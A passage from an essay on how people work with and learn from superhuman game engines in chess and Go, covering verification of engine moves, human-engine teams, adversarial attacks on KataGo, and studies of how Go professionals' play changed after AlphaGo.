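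The losses were mostly in tasks where people chose between options, and results were more promising in tasks where they created something. Few of these experiments resemble an expert working with a chess engine, so the average is a poor guide to how much such an expert would lose. It is better evidence that adding a person by default is risky.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people choose when to override a system only to the extent that they let people verify its answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In eight, people given explanations did better than either the person or the system alone. In three of those eight, people also did better than either alone when given only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the other five, which included solving mazes and answering factual questions, the explanation let people check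 the answer.

The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people check the AI's answer. New experiments that made this judgement in advance would be a stronger test of the pattern.

The results Chen and Talwalkar report from more practical settings fit the argument. Explanations from three popular methods did not improve the decisions of professional fraud analysts. In a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers, explanations made people more confident but worsened their decisions. People did better when the software highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile. The highlights let them judge the match directly, though they don't explain the model.

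### Checking a tactic, a strategic move and a layout

A chess tactic is close to the ideal case for verification. In Puri and colleagues' example, a player who would never have found the queen sacrifice on h7 can confirm in seconds that the king has to capture and then can't escape checkmate. It doesn't matter whether the engine found the move in the same way. Fok and Weld argue more generally that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision.

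Checking becomes harder when the engine recommends a move as the best one. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where a person has to decide which exit is nearest. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would not help people much, because they would still have to find the paths to the other two, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. A chess player checking whether a quiet move is best has the same problem with dozens of alternatives.

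People can check almost nothing about a strategic Go move this way. Explaining Move 37 by its influence in the centre would have sounded just as reasonable if the move had been a mistake. Playing out more continuations with the engine wouldn't show whether it was one, because the same network would evaluate them all. A player who can't check a move should usually accept it. Players can check a move themselves when it depends on a local fact they can work out, such as whether the opponent can capture a group.

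Engineers can check a chip layout without relying on intuition, though it might take days. To test a report's claim that moving a memory will fix a late signal, an engineer can make the change on a copy, run the later design steps and measure the timing. This can show which of two layouts is better, but not that no better layout exists.

Such a test makes overrides less risky. Suppose the person who overruled 100 suspicious outputs could test every change and undo the bad ones. They would fix 15 errors and create none, raising the joint accuracy from 89.0% to 96.5%. The mistaken overrides would only waste time. Engineers can therefore experiment more freely with a machine-made layout than a player can in the middle of a game.

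### People and engines in chess

Chess players have combined their own judgement with engine analysis since the 1990s. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He writes that the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

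In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters took part with engines, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill in directing the computers' analysis. He also writes that teams of people and machines outplayed even the strongest computers playing alone. People and engines complemented each other at a time when engines still made mistakes that a person could recognise.

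It is much harder today to show that people improve a chess engine's play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines and gives them days for each move, and in recent world championship finals nearly every game has ended in a draw. If an engine alone would also have drawn nearly every game, we can't tell from the results whether the person contributed anything. A good test would be to enter unaided engines anonymously, with the same thinking time, and see whether they lost more often than the human-engine teams.

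People still play an important part in preparing for games they must play without an engine. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, The Gradient's 2022 interview with the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has written extensively about engines, describes how this work has changed. Before a world championship match, each player's assistants, known as seconds, study openings with engines. They used to have to judge whether an engine's move was correct, but now they mostly have to turn its output into something a person can remember and use.

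Sadler runs many engine games from the same position and looks for patterns, such as whether exchanging queens helps. He says one commercial program that explains positions in words gives a very good insight along with about fifty irrelevant ones. He also describes an idea that Magnus Carlsen's team found by asking what AlphaZero would like, although Sadler had never seen AlphaZero do anything like it.

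A chess player's second may be right to reject the engine's first choice. Suppose that move gives an advantage of 0.30 pawns but requires the player to find six difficult moves in a row. If the player has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A simpler move worth 0.20 pawns would probably produce better results. The second can improve on a correct engine analysis by considering who has to play the next moves, which the engine's score leaves out.

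### A partner that allows for weaker play

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess engines that account for their partner's weakness. Each team in their experiments paired a strong engine with Maia, a network that imitates human players. They mostly used a version trained on games by Lichess players rated around 1100, roughly the 20th percentile.

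The teams played two chess variants. In "tag team", a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with a piece of that type. Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, has said that when he is the brain he often picks a worse move that suits his partner better.

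Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners. All three played against a team of Leela and the same Maia. This version of Leela has an estimated rating of about 3050.

- The tree agent adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia's own network, so its search expects moves that Maia would play.
- The expector uses models of the other players to predict what will happen after each candidate move. In tag team, it averages the winning chances over the four possible results of the next two coin tosses and chooses the move with the highest average.
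- The attuned agent is Leela's network with extra training on 10,000 team games.

In this table, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point:

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
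| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, yet their teams beat Leela's team. In the last row, two Maias together lost heavily, so being weak isn't enough to win.

In the expector's tag-team games, the expector played slightly worse than Leela, but its Maia partner outplayed Leela's Maia by a wider margin. The expector's moves reduced its team's winning chances by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. The expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21. If each partner makes half the moves, the average loss per move is 2.37 points for the expector's team and 2.69 for Leela's.

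However, only part of that difference came from helping its partner. A version of the expector that tried only to make the opposing Maia err scored 62.5%, while one that tried only to help its own Maia scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the tree agent's instructions made its partner's moves slightly worse than if Maia had chosen freely, and its team won partly by leading its opponents into larger mistakes. Someone who takes over a plan or a chip layout from a machine has no weak opponent to trap, so the 57.0% is the more relevant figure.

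The agents also had to be suited to their partner's style. Hamade and colleagues tested the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, using the generic Maia with the nearest rating to predict their moves. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23. But the expector designed for Maia scored only 44.0% when its partner was a weakened Stockfish of about Maia's strength. All the partners were programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people.

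Hamade and colleagues propose that a strong player's action is interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to continue from it. This test is useful for any system whose work a person has to finish, and it requires no explanation in words.

### Human solutions as training positions

People can also contribute before the system makes its decision. In 2019, Jane Street, the trading firm where David Wu developed KataGo, described an attempt to train the program on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Some early choices affect the result up to 100 moves later. People had spent many years of combined effort studying the problem and had written books about it, but earlier Go programs missed many of its key moves.

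Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week. About 70% of the practice games started from positions in the problem. About 12% of all games started from its opening position, and about 58% started from random points in earlier human solutions and in some of KataGo's own preferred lines. The training didn't use people's judgments about which moves were best, so the human solutions only affected which positions KataGo practised from.

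KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found, though it rediscovered one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in human side lines and three new moves in the main line. Black wins by three points in the best human solution, but White wins by one or two in KataGo's line. Early human study supported the new moves but was not conclusive, and in some variations KataGo still needed tens of thousands of playouts to find the right move reliably.

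This looks like a good example of complementarity, because people supplied positions that ordinary self-play would hardly ever reach, and the program then improved on their analysis. But Wu did not train a second copy from the opening position alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much the human solutions helped, or whether KataGo would have found the same lines given more time.

### Errors in Go that people can see

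Wu's account also mentioned that Go programs had trouble with large fights and unusual shapes. Three years later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed how serious such weaknesses could be. Its attacking program learned by playing against KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before the capture, often one move before.

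Even amateurs can beat the attacker, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. At 10 million playouts, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

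KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attacker won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old type caused the vulnerability.

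| Defending program | Attack | Playouts per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 65,536 | 42% |
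| Transformer network | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the same research group. Each defence worked against attacks the program had already encountered but failed against new ones. People see most of the new ring attacks as small variations on the old one and find them no harder to defend against.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones to set up a recapture of one. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that this rule almost never matters in ordinary games. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had evidently not learned that the rule could decide the game.

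Wu suggests a likely cause of the network's mistakes with rings in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it has two "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players judge whether an eye is real by checking the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because two eyes that look false can keep it alive. People sometimes make the same mistake, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples. The network needs far more examples, and such groups are rare in self-play.

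Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more training examples, but that nobody knows how to make networks fully reliable in them. There are too many combinations of ring size, eyes and neighbouring groups to cover. The newest network in the table dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't measure how vulnerable the current version is.

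Despite these weaknesses, KataGo is still stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage. So in most positions, a player who overrules KataGo will make the result worse.

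A ring of stones is a reason to look more closely at KataGo's evaluation. In 2022, a player could have improved on that evaluation in many of these positions just by distrusting it. KataGo now gets most of them right, so a player who overruled it every time they saw a ring would usually be wrong. To improve on it now, they would have to count the group's liberties and work out whether the opponent can capture it.

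## What Go professionals learned from machine play

Go professionals can seldom improve on KataGo's moves, but they can study them at length. They have had superhuman programs to learn from since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but these programs provide no verbal explanation of why a move is good. Professional Go is close to a natural experiment in learning without such explanations, because superhuman programs arrived at a known date and large databases record games from before and after it.

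### Better opening moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, although a game often lasts more than 200. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The score for a human move is

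$$\text{DQI}=100-(w_{\text{AI}}-w_{\text{human}})$$

where DQI stands for Decision Quality Index and the two $w$ terms are the winning chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97.

Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In the main analysis, a typical opening move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who improved this much would gain very roughly 18 percentage points during the opening against an opponent who had not improved.

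The whole improvement in the opening is worth about one point of territory. The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale reports in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that a program gives White a 60% chance of winning on an empty board when White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and 44% when White receives 6.5, so a single point changes White's chance by 16 percentage points.

*AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves in which a second research group also found that players made better decisions once Go programs became available. But players learn from programs like KataGo, and researchers use such programs to evaluate the players' moves. If the programs all rate one of two equally good moves slightly higher, players who copy that choice will appear to improve. This probably can't explain the whole rise, because KataGo is so much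 stronger than people, but it could inflate a difference of half a percentage point.

### Whether new moves caused the improvement

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. This move should come later each year as the database grows, but after superhuman AI arrived, it began to come earlier.

Their regression gives the average quality of these new moves and of all other moves. The table shows it in percentage points, relative to an ordinary move before AI:

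| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as the others, but they were still slightly worse on average. Each game has only one such move among the 60, so its extra improvement of about 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average for all moves and directly accounts for less than 2% of the overall gain. Leaving familiar sequences early might still have helped players find better moves later, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues say it remains to be established that AI led to novelty and that novelty led to better decisions.

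### Memorised moves

Players could score better simply by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The other moves had also improved.
- They looked at later moves in the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
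- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. These had also improved.

These would be good tests in chess, but tuesdaybornwhale argues that they miss how Go players memorise. Players learn *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner, and early in the game the corners hardly affect each other. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the whole-board position was new by move 7, but both players were still following memorised local sequences at move 36. Opening positions also often have ten or more nearly equal moves, so a move that differs from KataGo's first choice can still come from memory.

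This is a convincing objection to all three tests. However, tuesdaybornwhale also claims that players have not improved at all after move 60, citing an earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021). That study found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game, and no clear improvement after that. By move 100, the fighting has often spread well beyond the corners, so memorised patterns explain less of the improvement.

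### Moves alone and moves with variations

The 2021 study also compared two ways of learning from a machine. After AlphaGo's victory, professionals could replay its games but only guess how it would have responded to different moves. Leela Zero, an open-source program released on 25 October 2017, let them analyse any position. It displayed candidate moves, a winning chance for each, and the predicted continuation.

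Shin, Kim and Kim used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The gap between human and machine moves hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then narrowed clearly after Leela Zero's release. They conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone.

The study's best evidence that access to AI caused the improvement comes from South Korea's compulsory military service. Players who had little access to Go programs during their service barely improved, while other players did improve. A general shift toward moves that the judging program rates highly should have affected both groups, so the comparison makes it more likely that access to AI mattered.

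But soldiers also had little time to study or discuss games with other professionals, and they could play at most one tournament match a month. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the programs from that of full-time training. It also can't show which feature of the programs helped, because the civilians gained all of them at once.

Leela Zero gave players both variations and an unlimited supply of positions. The essayist Karlsson suggests that this mass exposure could itself have improved their play. Some of the later improvement may also have been a delayed effect of AlphaGo's games, if players needed a year or two to absorb them. The date of the change also depends on which program is taken as the start. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts its AI period in February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela became public.

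The historical record supports the claim that access to strong programs improved professionals' opening play. To isolate the value of variations, researchers would have to give one group of players recorded AI games and another the same games with variations, allow both the same study time, and test them later on new positions without a program.

### A more tangled board

Move quality doesn't show whether professionals now play a different kind of game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension", which is how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. In a high-tension position, a single move can affect several fights, so a player can't treat each fight separately as they could in a low-tension one.

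To calculate it, KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each point. The software divides the board into groups of connected stones and contested empty areas, adds a stone at a random point, and has KataGo estimate again. It repeats this with several random stones. Two parts of the board get a strong link if their estimated ownership tends to change together:

$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/L}\;\bigl|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\bigr|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

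Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the ownership of part $i$, and the bar means an average over the random stones. The first factor weakens the link as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, with a range $L$ that shrinks as the board fills up. The $E$ terms give more weight to groups in danger of capture and to large contested areas.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links, and it grows when many parts are linked to each other. For example, if three parts are all linked with strength 0.5, the tension is 1.0. If one of them becomes settled and loses its links, the tension falls to 0.5.

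Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves for about 150 professional games in each four-year period from 1980 to 2026. This total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professional games since 2016 also come close to those Leela Zero plays against itself.

Tension was already rising in the two periods before AlphaGo's victory, which is a problem for the claim that AlphaGo caused the change. A simple comparison of games before and after 2016 would count part of this older trend as AlphaGo's effect. Cerioli and colleagues fitted a straight line to all the periods, which shows that tension rose, but not that AlphaGo made it rise faster.

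The paper notes that the rise began soon after the release of Crazy Stone and other early programs based on Monte Carlo tree search. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and the paper gives no evidence that professionals learned this style from them. Online play and large game databases are other possible causes. AlphaGo may have accelerated the change, which would fit the peak in 2016–2019, but the four-year periods are too long to separate the effect of its games from that of Leela Zero's release.

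Higher tension doesn't mean better play. Random moves produce more tension than professional games do, and among amateurs it falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues explain that beginners create tension through crowded local fights, while professionals and engines create it by keeping distant parts of the board unsettled. To separate these styles, they also measured the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, and found modern professionals close to the engines.

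However, modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, play more often in contact with enemy stones, and capture more. Cerioli and colleagues doubt that such simple habits explain the rise in tension, but they attribute beginners' high tension to the same habits. Some of the rise among professionals could therefore come from more local fighting.

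If the middlegame has become harder, players may have learned more than Shin, Kim and Kim's measure shows. A player who makes as many mistakes as before in more complicated positions has become more skilful, but would score no better. Researchers could check this by comparing old and new games at equal levels of tension.

### Fewer patterns in the corners

Choi and colleagues found that professionals' play in the corners became much more uniform. They examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of all patterns played before 2017 and as much as 37% afterward. The most popular new pattern, which had rarely been played before, reached 18.7% by itself.

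A second measure adds up the squares of the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The study has no comparison group, but these measures had been stable for well over a decade, so AI is the most likely cause of such an abrupt change.

This is consistent with the finding that games became more novel, because a game can combine standard patterns in a new way. If every player uses the same five corner patterns, the four corners still allow 625 combinations, and more when the order of moves varies.

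The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players understand unexplained moves better and so can use them more. But the figures only show which patterns players adopted, and top players may have spent more time memorising them.

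Uniformity also has a benefit, because professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare every position. According to a program's estimates, the new patterns are also fairer to both sides than the old ones.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. He classified openings by the first two moves and calculated their effective number, which is how many equally common openings would be just as varied. The full database contains 256 openings, but their effective number is about 11 because eight of them cover 90% of the games.

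By this measure, diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level. Players developed no major new family of openings comparable to those of the 1930s.

The first two moves of a game, which Beheim analyzed, usually show only which corners the players take and where in those corners they place their stones. They can't show whether everyone then plays the same eight-move pattern. Both studies can be right, because AI left the main families of openings largely intact while making the details more uniform. Later programs learned without human games and still preferred similar openings, so people had evidently found many of the good ones on their own.

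Human play showed signs of this convergence before players could copy the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The share of matching moves then rose steeply from 2017.

### What the players say

Michelle Kim interviewed leading players for MIT Technology Review in February 2026. Her article, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (republished by Fanatical Futurist, 2026), describes professionals who try to copy AI moves as closely as possible, even when they don't know the reasons for them. Competing professionally without AI is now practically impossible.

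Lee Sedol told Kim that he had learned Go as an art. In the article, as quoted by towforce (2026) on the forum TalkChess, he objected that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Another top player said that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". She, at least, still doesn't understand every move after years of access to winning chances and continuations.

The article also reports that AI has given more people access to good training, and that more women are rising in the rankings as a result. This is plausible because a player no longer needs a place in a strong study group to get expert analysis. But the article describes players' experience, and the rise could have other causes too.

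It is also hard to tell how much professionals copy AI. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* repeats the article's figure that Shin Jin-seo chooses the AI's move more than 37% of the time. In Shin and colleagues' data, which mostly predate superhuman AI, about 40% of human opening moves matched KataGo's. A 37% match is therefore weak evidence of copying, since strong players often find the best move without help and some moves are obvious. The two figures may cover different stages of the game and different programs, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than earlier players did.

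### Asking an engine "what if?"

A professional can do more with an engine than read its first choice. Suppose KataGo recommends that Black push between two white stones and gives Black a 54% chance of winning. The player thinks White can simply cut the pushing stone off, but in KataGo's main line White retreats. The player can investigate in two steps:

1. The player enters the push and then the cut. Black's chance rises to 70%, and the continuation shows Black capturing the cutting stone in a ladder, a chase that runs diagonally across the board.
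2. The player moves a distant white stone into the path of the ladder and runs KataGo again. Black's chance after the push is now only 38%, and KataGo recommends another move.

In this invented example, the player uses a contrastive explanation to learn why White can't cut. The player then tests the suspected reason by changing the position, and learns when the push would fail. Together, these steps can produce a rule for later games: check the ladder before pushing.

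This works as an explanation even though KataGo's output doesn't identify the ladder, because the player supplies the concept. The explanation also depends on the player's skill. Someone who didn't think of the cut would not ask about it, and someone who didn't recognise the ladder would see only a list of moves.

Testing alternative moves with the program works less well when none of them clearly fails. If it gives two quiet moves winning chances of 54% and 51%, and all their continuations look reasonable, trying more replies may only produce more estimates from the same network, with the same blind spots.

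Players may also overestimate what they have learned. In the discussion of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a 2026 post by Vazquez Nuñez, one commenter compares this to reading a mathematical proof, which is much easier than constructing one. A good move can seem obvious once the engine has shown it, even though the player would not find a similar move alone. The four world champions who studied AlphaZero's chess ideas had to solve new puzzles without its help, but professional Go players' private study usually includes no such test.

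Another commenter suggests playing a complete game without AI before comparing one's moves with the program's. Players could also write down the reply they expect before they see the engine's continuation. If they still expect the wrong reply in similar positions a month later, they have probably memorised the move without learning why it works.
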